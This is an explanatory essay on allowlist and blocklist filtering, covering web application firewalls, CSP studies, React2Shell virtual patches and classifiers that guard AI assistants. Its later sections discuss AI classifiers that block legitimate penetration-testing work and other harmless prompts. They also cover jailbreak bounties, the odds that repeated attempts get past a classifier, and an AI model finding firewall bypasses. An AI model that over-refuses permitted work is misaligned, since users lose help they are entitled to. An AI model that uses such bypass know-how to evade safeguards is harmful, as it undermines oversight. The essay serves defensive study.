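Marcus Ranum, who had worked on firewalls in the early 1990s, made the case more bluntly in a 2005 essay, which SamT's *Easy Read* (2010) reproduces. He put "default permit" and "enumerating badness" at the top of a list of the six dumbest ideas in computer security. A typical antivirus program then recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer and regularly used about 15. He thought it absurd to track the viruses when he could track the programs. A computer that ran only those 30 programs would block a new virus even if no antivirus company had seen it.

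The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because one signature can match many related viruses, and the owner of an allowlist has to revise it whenever an approved program changes. An approved program can also do harm if it opens a malicious file. But Ranum's argument doesn't depend on the exact ratio, because the owner of a computer can find out which programs it needs but can't control how many viruses criminals write.

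Ranum had tried the idea on a website for an online bank. His client wanted a device in front of the site to divert known attacks. He persuaded them to instead divert every request that didn't match a complete list of correctly formed page addresses. He wrote that the site had "withstood the test of time quite well", though he gave no figures.

Other security specialists mostly agreed with the principle but doubted that people could follow it. Miessler called it a great idea but of no practical use to the everyday administrator, who maintains someone else's software and can barely get permission to install updates. He thought default denial belonged in the design of future products. Cruz (2005), in *Hacking*, asked how owners could allow only valid traffic when they didn't know what valid traffic looked like. He saw blocklists as a useful stopgap while developers repair a known flaw. Atwood,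 in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, also accepted them for "spot fixes" but not as the main defence.

Ranum had anticipated the complaint that company networks were too complicated for this. He replied that a technology chief who didn't know which programs the company ran couldn't plan for growth or disasters either. That is a fair answer about programs, but it doesn't really answer Cruz's objection about traffic. A company can know that it runs an online shop without knowing every form of request its software accepts.

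Massacci questions the principle itself. If a filing system refuses a request, the user still has the information they had before, so refusal is safe. This isn't true of software that controls machinery. He cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the aircraft's software overrode the pilots and put the plane into a dive. Massacci doesn't discuss chatbots, but refusing a chatbot user's request isn't always safe either. If a filter refuses all questions about poisons, a child who has just swallowed bleach may come to harm because the parent can't get advice.

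### One form field, two policies

An allowlist WAF needs a description of every legitimate request. AppShield, the early product from Sanctum, built one from the pages the application sent out. Suppose the bookshop sends a customer an order form with a menu of quantities from 1 to 10 and a hidden field containing the price. This kind of filter records the allowed quantities and the price. When the customer submits the form, the filter accepts a quantity of 3 but rejects −3 or a different price, without needing a signature for either attack. The method works less well when scripts in a page build new requests in the browser, because those requests don't appear in the page the filter examined.

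Later products learned a profile from traffic instead. The WAF monitors traffic for days or weeks and records which pages exist, which fields each one has, and what lengths and characters are normal for each field. This also covers requests built by scripts, but the profile is accurate only if the traffic is representative of legitimate use. If the bookshop's customers order gift vouchers mainly in December, a WAF that learned in June may block those orders. The WAF may also record an attack as normal if it happens during the learning period.

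Take the field for a US postcode. An allowlist rule can require exactly five digits:

$$\texttt{[0-9]\{5\}}$$

The field can then contain only 100,000 different values. None includes an apostrophe or a letter, so the field can't hold the SQL injection from the bookshop's search box. A blocklist rule for the same field would list quotation marks, suspicious combinations of SQL words and whatever else its author had seen attackers use, but it would accept any technique the author hadn't seen.

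The five-digit rule also works better against text that an attacker has encoded twice. Any leftover encoding contains characters that aren't digits, so the WAF rejects the request without having to decode it further. The rule still fails if the WAF and the application locate the field in different places, as they did in many of the bypasses that Akhavani and colleagues found.

Such a tight rule can reject legitimate input. Some Americans write their postcode with a hyphen and four more digits, and Canadian postcodes contain letters. A field for names has to allow the apostrophe in O'Reilly, and a field for book reviews has to accept nearly anything. A request in the correct format can also be illegitimate. If the shop's order numbers have five digits, a visitor who types another customer's number satisfies the rule, and only the application can tell whose order it is.

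### Why blocklists prevailed

A supplier can write one blocklist, such as the Core Rule Set, and use it to protect thousands of customers. An allowlist describes a single application, so somebody has to write and maintain it for that application. If the bookshop adds a field for gift messages, its allowlist needs a new rule the same day, but its blocklist probably needs no change. Ranum complained that buyers of blocklists were paying other people so that they didn't have to know what was good themselves. Buying a blocklist may still be sensible for a small shop with no security staff.

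Saltzer and Schroeder admired how quickly errors in an allowlist show up, but this is also a commercial problem, because the errors are noticed when they stop customers from buying something. An error in a blocklist may cost the business nothing for years. A manager choosing between the two therefore sees the harm done by an allowlist much more clearly.

These explanations are plausible, but the people who offered them in 2005 relied on experience, not measurements. The Cloud Security Alliance's respondents lend them some support, having complained that a WAF has too little information about the application. A different allowlist, enforced by browsers, provides better evidence of the work involved.

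### Allowlists that trust too much

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to include hostile code in a page it sends to other people. If the bookshop displays a review without neutralising any code in it, every reader's browser runs that code as though the shop had written it. The proper fix is to treat reviews as text. As a second defence, the shop can send a Content Security Policy (CSP) with each page, which tells the browser where scripts may come from. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* gives the example of a company that allows scripts from only one folder on a server it trusts.

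Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages and found these policies on about 1.7 million hosts. After removing duplicates, they had 26,011 distinct policies, and they judged 94.72% of these to be bypassable. A bypassable policy wouldn't stop an attacker who had already found a way to insert code into the page, but the figure doesn't measure how many sites have such a flaw.

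| Policies | Number | Allow any script written into the page | List an unsafe host | Bypassable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 84.38% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced and meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 87.63% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Strict | 2,437 | 0% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

Most policies failed because they allowed any script written directly into the page, which is where an attacker's code often ends up. Many sites relied on such scripts and would have had to rewrite much of their code to remove them. These failures provide little evidence about how well allowlists work, because the sites' owners had in effect turned the allowlist off.

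The strict policies are a better test, and automated checks could still bypass half of them. The usual cause was a host that the site's owner had good reason to trust. Some hosts offer a service that returns data inside a script and lets the requester choose part of that script. Others store a popular programming library that can run instructions it finds in the page. Neither is dangerous by itself, so the host's owner has no reason to remove it, but either can let an attacker run code on another site that has listed the host. Of the 15 hosts listed most often, 14 had a problem of this sort, although for two of them it mattered only if the policy also used another common setting. Nine of the 15 belonged to Google, where all four researchers worked.

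Long lists were much less safe than short ones. If each host independently has a probability *q* of being unsafe, the chance that a list of *n* hosts contains at least one unsafe host is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With *q* at 20% and 12 hosts, the median number in the study, the formula gives 93%. Weichselbaum and colleagues bypassed 94.8% of policies of that length. Real hosts aren't independent, because the same popular ones appear on many lists, but the formula shows why allowing many hosts is risky even if most of them are sound. Even if the problems on the ten hosts that caused the most bypasses had been fixed, attackers could still have bypassed 66% of policies.

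Google's experience shows how much upkeep such a list needs. In February 2015 it introduced one for Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. Changes to the application and the services it used forced five major revisions that year. Although the team tried to keep the list tight, it grew to 15 long entries, at least one of them unsafe.

The team then stopped listing hosts. For each page, the server generates a random number called a nonce, puts it in the policy and attaches it to every script the developers intended to include. The browser runs only scripts with the right nonce, which an attacker who inserts code can't predict. Weichselbaum and colleagues also proposed a setting called "strict-dynamic", which lets an approved script load others without a list of hosts. When their paper was published, the Maps team hadn't had to change the new policy. This is still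 default denial, but it approves individual scripts rather than everything a host might serve. It fails if the attacker can insert code inside an approved script or choose the address from which an approved script loads another.

*Web Mitigation Metrics*, from Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, calls the stricter form of CSP a reasonable approach that the project would like to encourage. Adoption has been slow. Report URI's *Ten Years of Web Security* (2026) examined 170,057 policies in June 2026 and found a nonce in 24.7% and strict-dynamic in 1.6%. In 2016, fewer than 1% of the policies that Weichselbaum and colleagues studied had a nonce, though the two samples differ, so the comparison is rough. In the 2026 data, 46.8% of policies had the setting that allows any script written into the page. That figure may overstate the problem, because modern browsers ignore the setting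 if the policy also has a nonce, and some sites include both to support old browsers.

### Allowlists for narrow assistants

A company that offers an assistant for one task can describe what the assistant is for. A travel assistant can then refuse a request for help with a weapon because it has nothing to do with travel, without having to recognise that it is about a weapon. This works even for kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

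Uber uses this method for its customer-facing AI agents. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that checks each message before it reaches the agent and each answer before it reaches the user. Uber keeps an allowlist and a blocklist for every agent, both in ordinary language. The entries describe kinds of request, because nobody could list every sentence a customer might type. The classifier is a language model that receives the lists along with the message and returns a single verdict, allow or block.

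Another language model drafts the allowlist from the agent's code, tools and product requirements, much as AppShield worked from the application's pages. The classifier then runs on live traffic without blocking anything, so staff can find legitimate requests that the draft omitted. This resembles a WAF's learning period, although people review the changes before they take effect. The comparisons with WAFs are inferences. Uber keeps its list of attack techniques centrally, so a new entry protects every agent at once, which has long been a selling point of blocklists.

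The system also refuses prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of traffic, without examining them. Some customers presumably lose a legitimate answer, but attackers can't hide a request beyond the inspection limit, as they can with many WAFs.

Pal and colleagues tested five versions of the classifier on 2,000 messages involving four assistants, for office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. Of these, 1,004 were legitimate, 500 were attacks and 496 were outside the assistant's job. Many in the last group were ordinary requests sent to the wrong assistant.

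| What the classifier received | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% | 85.7% |
| Allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% | 93.2% |
| Allowlist, revised once | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% | 95.9% |
| Blocklist | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% | 71.2% |
| Revised allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% | 94.9% |

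The blocklist's low accuracy comes mainly from out-of-scope messages, many of which the assistant could answer without harm. Attacks are more relevant to misuse, and the blocklist alone caught fewer of them than a general description of the assistant did. It also blocked more than twice as many legitimate messages.

Whether a blocklist is worth adding to a good allowlist depends on how much harm a missed attack would do, though Pal and colleagues conclude that it adds nothing useful. In their test, adding the blocklist reduced missed attacks from 15 to 4 and missed out-of-scope messages from 32 to 16, but it raised the number of legitimate messages blocked from 36 to 82. Half of the test messages were unwanted, and real traffic should contain a much smaller share. If 1% of 10,000 messages were unwanted, the blocklist would stop about three more unwanted messages and block about 450 more legitimate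 ones. A bank might accept that to prevent fraudulent transfers, but a company that answers questions about hotels probably wouldn't.

The test favours the allowlist because the researchers used that same list to decide which messages were legitimate. A high score therefore shows that the classifier follows the list, but not that the list covers what customers need. Most of the attacks also came from templates, because the language model the researchers asked to write them refused. In a separate comparison of models for one of Uber's real agents, the chosen classifier approved 15% of a general collection of attacks. Uber reports that in production it wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2%, but doesn't give the counts behind these rates.

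The banking assistant had the worst results for both attacks and legitimate messages. With the revised allowlist, the classifier missed 6.6% of attacks on the assistant and blocked 6.4% of its legitimate messages, probably because a fraudulent transfer looks much like an honest one. As with the five-digit order number, the request can have an acceptable form but come from the wrong person. An allowlist of topics does little to stop misuse that stays within those topics.

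For that kind of misuse, a company can restrict what the assistant can do. A banking assistant may need only a few functions, and ordinary code can refuse a transfer to an account the customer hasn't approved. Listing permitted actions is much easier than listing permitted sentences. Persona Guardrail doesn't inspect these intermediate actions, though Pal and colleagues plan to add such checks.

### General assistants and written policies

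A general assistant has no comparable boundary. People use it for schoolwork, medical questions, programming and many things its developer never imagined, so a filter that refused everything unfamiliar would make it much less useful. Broader entries don't solve the problem, because an entry such as "questions about chemistry" would admit dangerous questions along with harmless ones, just as a CSP that allows an entire host also admits the unsafe services on it. There is also no obvious equivalent of the nonce. A web developer can mark the approved scripts because they chose them, but nobody can mark harmless prompts before users have written them.

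A developer could still apply default denial within a small, dangerous field. For example, it could refuse questions about modifying viruses unless they belong to a listed harmless type, such as school-level explanations of how vaccines work. Granting access to verified users is also a partial allowlist, but of people instead of requests.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* uses a written policy that combines features of a blocklist and an allowlist by naming both harmful and harmless categories. A language model generates examples of each, and the developer trains the classifier on them. Suppose the policy names the production of nerve agents as harmful and the safe use of household cleaners as harmless, and a user asks why some pesticides kill bees, which neither category mentions. A blocklist would let the question through, while a strict allowlist would refuse it. The classifier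 estimates how closely the question resembles the harmful examples and blocks it only if the score exceeds a threshold.

The harmless categories help the classifier learn where a harmful category ends, which should reduce false positives on harmless questions that use similar words. They don't work as permissions, so a harmful request unlike anything in the training examples will probably pass. For unfamiliar requests, the system therefore still behaves more like a blocklist.

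Changing such a policy means generating new examples and retraining the classifier. Uber avoids this by giving its classifier the lists with every message, so staff can change a rule by editing the text. The fixed instructions and lists make up about 93% of the classifier's input, so Uber stores the results of processing them and reuses those results for the next message instead of processing the same text again.

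## Filter rules as temporary patches

Uber's staff can change what their classifier blocks by editing a list, which is much quicker than rebuilding the assistant behind it. Website operators have relied on the same difference in speed for about twenty years. When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used program, a WAF supplier can write a rule within hours to block attacks on it, while the owners of the affected sites may need weeks to install a corrected version. The rule is called a virtual patch because it stops attackers from easily reaching the flaw but doesn't fix it.

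### Why sites stay unpatched

OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* recommends fixing the code wherever possible. But the developers may be busy, the code may belong to another company, or changing it may require a new project with the outside contractors who wrote it. Even when an update is ready, installing it can break a working site, and some owners don't know they use the affected software, according to *$170k in Bypasses* (2026) by the security company Hacktron.

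Verizon's annual study of data breaches suggests that patching is getting slower. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They had fully fixed only 26% of the entries on a US government list of flaws that attackers already use, down from 38%. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes the study's lead author, Alex Pinto, as saying that asking people to patch faster was no longer an argument because "it's impossible".

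OWASP argues for virtual patching on the grounds that "50% reduction in 10 minutes is better than 100% reduction in 48 hrs". Suppose attacks arrive at a steady rate. An owner who waits 48 hours for a complete fix is exposed to every attack in that time, while a filter rule that stops half of them lets through only about 24 hours' worth. But if the owner never installs the fix, the rule keeps letting half the attacks through, and by the end of the fourth day as many have got through as would have during the 48-hour wait. The best policy is to use the rule first and then install the fix, as OWASP advises.

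A virtual patch can be an allowlist even where an allowlist for the whole site would be impractical. OWASP's example accepts only digits in one field of a flawed shopping plug-in. OWASP warns against blocking only the exact text that a tester used to demonstrate a flaw, since an attacker can easily change it. It also recommends running a new rule in log-only mode first, which is hard to do in an emergency.

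Rules for specific flaws can be slow to arrive too. Miggo's *Beat the Bypass* claims that WAF vendors often take 41 days to release one, almost as long as Verizon's median for installing the real fix, though the two studies may start counting at different points. Help Net Security's *More than half of public vulnerabilities bypass leading WAFs* reports that, across more than 360 flaws Miggo studied, 52% of exploits got past the WAFs' default rules, while rules tailored to each flaw raised coverage above 91%. Miggo sells a competing form of protection, so it benefits if the standard rules look slow and weak.

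### React2Shell

In December 2025, suppliers took much less than 41 days. React is a free library for building web pages, and a newer part, React Server Components, runs some of an application on the web server. The browser packs data into a special format and the server unpacks it. On 29 November, security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported to Meta, which maintains React, that a flaw in the unpacking let an outsider run their own code on the server. As in SQL injection, the software treated a visitor's data as instructions. An attacker needed only one request and no account. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, soon became known as React2Shell and received the maximum severity score of 10.

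*Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React Team, 2025) reports that Meta's researchers confirmed the flaw on 30 November. By 1 December there was a fix, and the React team began working with hosting companies on temporary protection. The team published the fix and disclosed the flaw on 3 December.

The hosting companies used the interval to install filter rules. Vercel hosts websites and develops Next.js, a popular framework built on React. It brought in Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and others before the flaw became public. Cloudflare turned on its rule at 17:00 GMT on 2 December and set it to block by default, even for customers on the free plan. It had seen no attempted attacks when it made its announcement the next day (Cloudflare, 2025).

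Attackers started within hours of the disclosure, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) reports that a working public exploit took about 30 hours to appear, so the early attempts may have been mostly scans or failed experiments. Cloudflare's rules matched 582 million requests over the first nine days, but that number overstates the attacks because the tools that sent the most requests included scanners that security teams use to find vulnerable sites.

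JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) shows what could happen to a site without protection. Two days after the disclosure, an attacker installed cryptocurrency-mining software on an unpatched server. Over the next two days, other attackers added several back doors, and one replaced the website with a warning in four languages to install the patch. The owner learned of the break-in only when a user reported the warning, more than 54 hours after the first installation. By then neither a filter rule nor an update would have removed the intruders, so JPCERT/CC, which coordinates security incident responses in Japan, advises owners to check for an existing break-in when they patch.

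It is hard to say how quickly websites installed the fix. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, counted 77,664 exposed addresses at first and 28,964 by 7 December, CyberInsider reported. A better scan the next day found more than 165,000, according to Cyber Security News, so the earlier counts had missed most of them. As late as April 2026, Cisco Talos reported that one group had used React2Shell to compromise at least 766 machines and had stolen database credentials from about nine in ten of them.

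Cloudflare and Vercel both urged customers to update immediately. Their warnings are persuasive because both companies sell filters and would gain from customers believing that the filter was enough. The React team also told users not to depend on their hosts' temporary measures.

Some flaws can't have a safe virtual patch. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* discusses twelve later flaws, which Cloudflare learned about with "minimal advance notice". Existing rules covered one, and Cloudflare was still investigating two others. For five, a customer could write a rule for its own site, but the same rule might break other people's applications. For the remaining four, Cloudflare considered it impossible to write a safe rule even for a single site. React2Shell was unusually well suited to filtering because the suppliers had time to prepare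 and the attack had features that legitimate requests rarely shared.

### Paying people to bypass the filter

Vercel expected attackers to look for ways around its rules, so it paid researchers to find them first. The company reports in *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* that it offered $50,000 for each unique technique that got past its WAF. HackerOne, which runs such bounty programmes, opened this one to the public in under six hours.

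| Result of the programme | Number |
|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 116 |
| Reports submitted | 156 |
| Reports that Vercel validated | 38 |
| Unique bypass techniques | 20 |
| Total paid | About $1 million |

For each valid report, Vercel's engineers reproduced the bypass, turned it into an automated test, changed the rules and deployed them worldwide. They made 20 updates in the first 48 hours. The average response time fell from two hours to thirty minutes as they refined the process. Every later version of the filter has to pass the same tests, so a rule change shouldn't reopen an old bypass unnoticed.

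The 20 techniques also show how incomplete the first rules were. Judging by the examples that Vercel and Hacktron describe, most of them exploited differences in how the WAF and the application processed the same request. Davidson found one that encoded text in more layers than the WAF would decode, so Vercel made the WAF decode every layer. Most reports arrived in the first 24 hours, and later ones were more elaborate. That pattern suggests the easy bypasses were running out, although some researchers may have stopped looking.

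Hacktron's team, which earned $170,000, learned something about the filter from each fix. They inferred that Vercel eventually stopped trying to interpret the form in each request exactly as the application would. Instead, the WAF searched the raw text of the whole request for signs of the attack. This removed a large class of mismatches between how the WAF and the application read a request, but it made the filter slower and may have increased false positives.

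This kind of bounty works only if engineers can repair the filter quickly. Otherwise the company would be paying for a growing list of bypasses that attackers might discover independently. Vercel also shared the techniques with other hosting companies, so the bounty improved their filters too.

### A second layer that reveals the misses

Vercel added a second defence inside the running application. React2Shell depends on JavaScript's ability to turn text into code while a program runs, and Vercel's layer blocks this ability while React is processing a page. Vercel expected that no legitimate application would need it there, and a trial found none that did. By 19 December, the layer covered 96% of the traffic on Vercel. Deno, another hosting company, had been the first to deploy a defence like this.

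The second layer stops the action that the attack is trying to cause, so it doesn't have to recognise disguised text. It also records each block. If an attack gets past the WAF and triggers this layer, Vercel's security team receives an alert about a bypass it would otherwise have missed.

From these records, Vercel concluded with "high confidence" that its WAF had been highly effective. It didn't publish the number of alerts, however, so readers can't check this. If the WAF blocked *k* attacks and the second layer caught another *m*, the share that the WAF missed is

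$$\frac{m}{k+m}.$$

Vercel puts *k* at over 6 million. With 60 alerts, the WAF would have missed about 0.001% of attacks, and with 60,000 it would have missed about 1%. A company might call either result highly effective, but 60,000 successful attacks would have been a disaster without the second layer. The formula also counts only attacks that the second layer could detect, and coverage may have been below 96% in the first days, when attackers were most active.

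An AI developer could try to measure a classifier's misses in a similar way, by running a slower and more accurate check on some of the conversations it allowed. This is difficult when misuse is rare. In the earlier example, 10 of every million prompts are harmful and the classifier misses 5% of those, so on average one harmful prompt gets through in every two million. Even a perfect check of a random 1% of allowed prompts would find only one miss per 200 million prompts. The developer would find more misses by checking suspicious accounts instead, but the result would be less informative about misuse in general.

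### When the filter itself breaks

Cloudflare's response to React2Shell led to an outage on 5 December. Its WAF stored up to 128 kilobytes of each request's body in memory for inspection, but Next.js applications accept up to 1 megabyte by default, so an attacker might have hidden the harmful part beyond the limit. Cloudflare began raising the limit to 1 megabyte through a system that rolls out changes gradually. Meanwhile, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing WAF rules couldn't handle the larger size, and they switched it off because they didn't need it at the time (Cloudflare (2025)).

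They made this second change through a different system, which reaches every server within seconds. The change exposed a years-old programming error in Cloudflare's older proxy software. The software correctly skipped the test rules, but then looked for their results and failed when there were none. From 08:47 UTC, the affected customers' sites returned an error message for almost every request. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. Engineers reversed the change, and service was back to normal by 09:12.

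OWASP tells operators that virtual patches need less testing than ordinary updates because they don't change the application's code. Cloudflare's outage is a reason to be careful with that advice, even though neither the React2Shell rule nor the larger limit caused it. A fault in a filter that handles every request can take down sites whose own code works, including sites that never had the flaw being patched.

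Cloudflare's WAF in effect failed closed, letting nothing through once it broke, although nobody had decided that it should. Cloudflare now plans to make its critical systems fail open if they receive a faulty configuration file. They would log the error and either return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services may let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

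Failing open on 5 December would have kept the affected sites available but unfiltered while attackers were looking for vulnerable servers. If the 582 million rule matches were spread evenly over time and across Cloudflare's traffic, about 325,000 would have fallen within the outage on the affected sites. Most of those requests would have been harmless scans or attacks on sites without the flaw. For the owner of an unpatched site, one successful request could be much worse than 25 minutes offline, but an owner who had already updated would have preferred the filter to fail open. Returning to the last working rules would have suited both owners, provided that the fault hadn't affected those rules too.

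Filters can also fail open for a single request, letting it through when they can't inspect it. Check Point's *WAF Security Test Results 2026* found that several WAFs, including Cloudflare's, let very large requests through when attackers had padded them with extra text. Amazon's and Microsoft's were stricter, which may force operators to make exceptions for applications that handle a lot of data. Check Point included its own WAF in the test and rated it among the best on this measure. Hacktron's researchers inferred that Vercel's filter at first let through requests it couldn't interpret, but was blocking such requests half a day later.

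AI developers also have to decide whether to answer or refuse requests when a classifier crashes or times out. They can decide this separately for each classifier. For example, a chatbot could keep answering everyday questions while its insult classifier is down, but refuse questions about viruses until its biology classifier is working again.

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them but had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It took the strictest course and suspended both models for everyone on 12 June, then restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The suspension was a deliberate response to a legal order rather than a filter malfunction, but it shows that failing closed can cut off all users when the missing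 check concerns only some of them.

### How persistence defeats a good filter

Even a filter that works as designed will miss some attacks, and an attacker may be able to keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success follows from the same formula as the chance that a list of hosts contains an unsafe one. For a filter that misses 1% of attempts, 300 tries give

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95.$$

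A filter that stops 99% of attacks therefore has about a 95% chance of failing at least once against somebody who tries 300 times.

| Share of attempts missed | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A rule always blocks or always allows a given request, so sending a blocked request 300 times achieves nothing. Suppose attackers use 100 techniques equally often, and a filter misses 1% of attacks because it always misses one technique and always blocks the other 99. An attacker who knows only one technique has a 1% chance of success however often they repeat it, while an attacker who can try all 100 is certain to succeed.

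Skilled attackers also learn from failure. Hacktron's team sent the filter test requests, formed a theory of how it worked and used it to choose the next request. This made their later attempts much more likely to succeed than random ones. Once somebody publishes a working technique, other people can succeed on their first try, and the filter's past detection rate is a poor predictor of its performance against them. The rate becomes useful again once the defender blocks the new technique, which is why Vercel's response times matter.

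Bans reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. If a service closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker needs about 30 accounts to make 300 attempts. Banning internet addresses is weaker protection because attackers can often use many of them. Cloudflare's React2Shell rules matched requests from an average of 3,598 different addresses an hour. Ten attempts from each of those addresses would total nearly 36,000.

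A successful bypass may also gain an attacker less against a chatbot than against a web server. One React2Shell request could give the attacker control of the machine, but somebody planning a complicated crime may need answers to many different questions, and a technique that works for one may fail for the next. If a project needs 20 forbidden answers and each requires a separate bypass, the user would need about 2,000 tries on average against a classifier that misses 1% of independent attempts. A technique that works for every question removes this protection, so a developer should treat it as a far more serious failure than a single bad answer.

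### Updating an AI classifier

AI developers can patch their filters in much the same way, though the sources on React2Shell don't draw this comparison. The fastest change is to lower a classifier's threshold, which takes effect as soon as it is deployed. This is also the crudest remedy, because it blocks more harmless prompts on every subject, including ones unrelated to the new attack. Editing a written policy or retraining the classifier can take longer, but neither requires changing the language model.

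Anthropic made such a change to Fable 5 when the model was already in use. When the safeguards flag a biology question, the system may switch to a less capable model, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update on 7 August, about two months after the model's release, that reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. The update made the safeguards less disruptive, whereas a virtual patch normally adds a restriction. Judging its whole effect would also require knowing how many harmful requests the safeguards missed before and after.

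Updates can also make a filter more disruptive. In June, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might get more false positives as it refined its classifiers "to respond to new threats". The company was discussing safeguards against the use of Fable 5 to develop other advanced AI models, but other filters have the same problem. A developer who learns of a new bypass can block a wide range of prompts at once, then narrow the rule after seeing which harmless prompts it catches.

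Anthropic's classifiers for computer security seem to follow this pattern. According to SecurityBrief UK, Fable 5 has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so it may block harmless prompts that the classifiers can't clearly identify as safe. Many of the blocked actions are part of ordinary professional security testing, and Anthropic intends to restrict them until it has better controls for giving access to trusted users. This temporary patch has no fixed end date and considerably hinders penetration testers in the meantime. Anthropic also says that the classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience.

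Anthropic also has a bounty programme for these safeguards. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* reports that researchers can submit possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, the company that ran Vercel's programme. Anthropic has also proposed a five-level severity scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what the user can do, how many kinds of task they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. ThreatCluster is a news aggregator and blames a jailbreak for the June suspension, which Anthropic attributes to export controls, so its details may be unreliable.

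An AI bounty needs a scale like this because a successful bypass is harder to recognise. Vercel could run a submitted attack against a test site and see whether the attacker's code ran, whereas an AI developer has to decide whether an answer would really help somebody do harm. SecurityWeek describes a dispute over Fable 5 in which a researcher shared what looked like dangerous outputs, but Anthropic concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic added that its safeguards are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals doesn't switch them off. Anthropic was judging claims about its own product, so an independent reviewer could have made its conclusion more convincing.

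The most useful figure for comparing AI bounties with Vercel's would be the time between a valid report and a working fix. It should come with the number of harmless prompts the fix blocks, since a developer could respond in minutes by refusing every prompt on the subject. Vercel's thirty minutes may be unrealistic for classifiers that need retraining, because the developer has to check the new version on ordinary prompts as well as on the attack.

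Automation is likely to make slow responses more dangerous. After the bounty ended, Hacktron tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025, could find the same bypasses. The model did poorly when it couldn't test its ideas. When Hacktron gave it a reconstruction of the WAF's code, a local copy of the system and tools for sending requests, it found every bypass the team had found by hand. Defenders can use AI models too, and Vercel reported that they were surprisingly good at turning complicated bypass reports into repeatable tests.

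## The argument over filtering at the edge or fixing the application

During React2Shell, Cloudflare and Vercel told customers to treat filter rules as a stopgap and install the fix. A website owner with a working filter may be tempted to skip the fix, and security engineers have long argued over how acceptable that is. Payment-card companies had to take a position in writing because they set security rules for the businesses that accept their cards.

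### The card industry's two options

Five payment card companies formed the PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Requirement 6.6 of version 1.1 gave businesses two ways to protect public-facing web applications. They could hire application security specialists to review all their custom code or install an application-layer firewall. The Council at first only recommended doing one of these, but made it compulsory after 30 June 2008.

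Businesses disagreed about what counted as a review. Grossman (2007), the founder of a company that sold website security testing, published the Council's reply to a question about scanning tools. The Council thought such a tool "may well" be enough if the business had staff who could understand the findings and make the changes. It settled the matter formally in April 2008, when PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Issues Information Supplements* (2008) announced that the review option had four alternatives. The October edition of the guidance, PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008), kept only two, both of which involved testing a running application from outside. A business could now choose the "review" option without anybody reading its code for that purpose.

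The Council wrote that using both options would be ideal, but it accepted either one because both together might cost too much. It added that a WAF doesn't remove the need for secure software development. It thought an assessment could protect an application at least as well as a WAF if the business fixed the flaws before putting the application online. It considered an assessment probably the better choice for applications with unusual data formats, which a WAF might not be able to interpret.

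The clarification addressed real confusion. SC Magazine's *Good web application security requires multiple approaches* recalls people asking whether a WAF meant they no longer had to write secure applications, although another part of the standard plainly required them to. A second SC Magazine article blamed vendors for presenting the choice as either a WAF or expensive outside code reviews. It argued that the Council really wanted businesses to find and correct flaws.

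Ivan Ristić, who made his living from WAFs, had concerns about the original rule. In *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?* (2008), he predicted that most businesses would buy a WAF as the "less ugly choice" to avoid a long and costly code review, and that some might install it and never actively use it. He thought organisations should use both methods. He also wanted the Council to require continuous use of a WAF, for instance for blocking, virtual patching or monitoring, as it already did for intrusion detection systems.

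Ristić was happier with the clarification. In *PCI Council clarifies Requirement 6.6, ends ambiguities* (2008), he wrote that its best sentence was the warning that installing a WAF doesn't guarantee compliance, because the business must also position, configure, administer and monitor it properly. His earlier worry was still reasonable. In Ponemon's survey eleven years later, 43% of WAFs only raised alerts, though the survey doesn't show how many of their owners had bought them to satisfy the card companies.

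### Version 4 makes the filter compulsory

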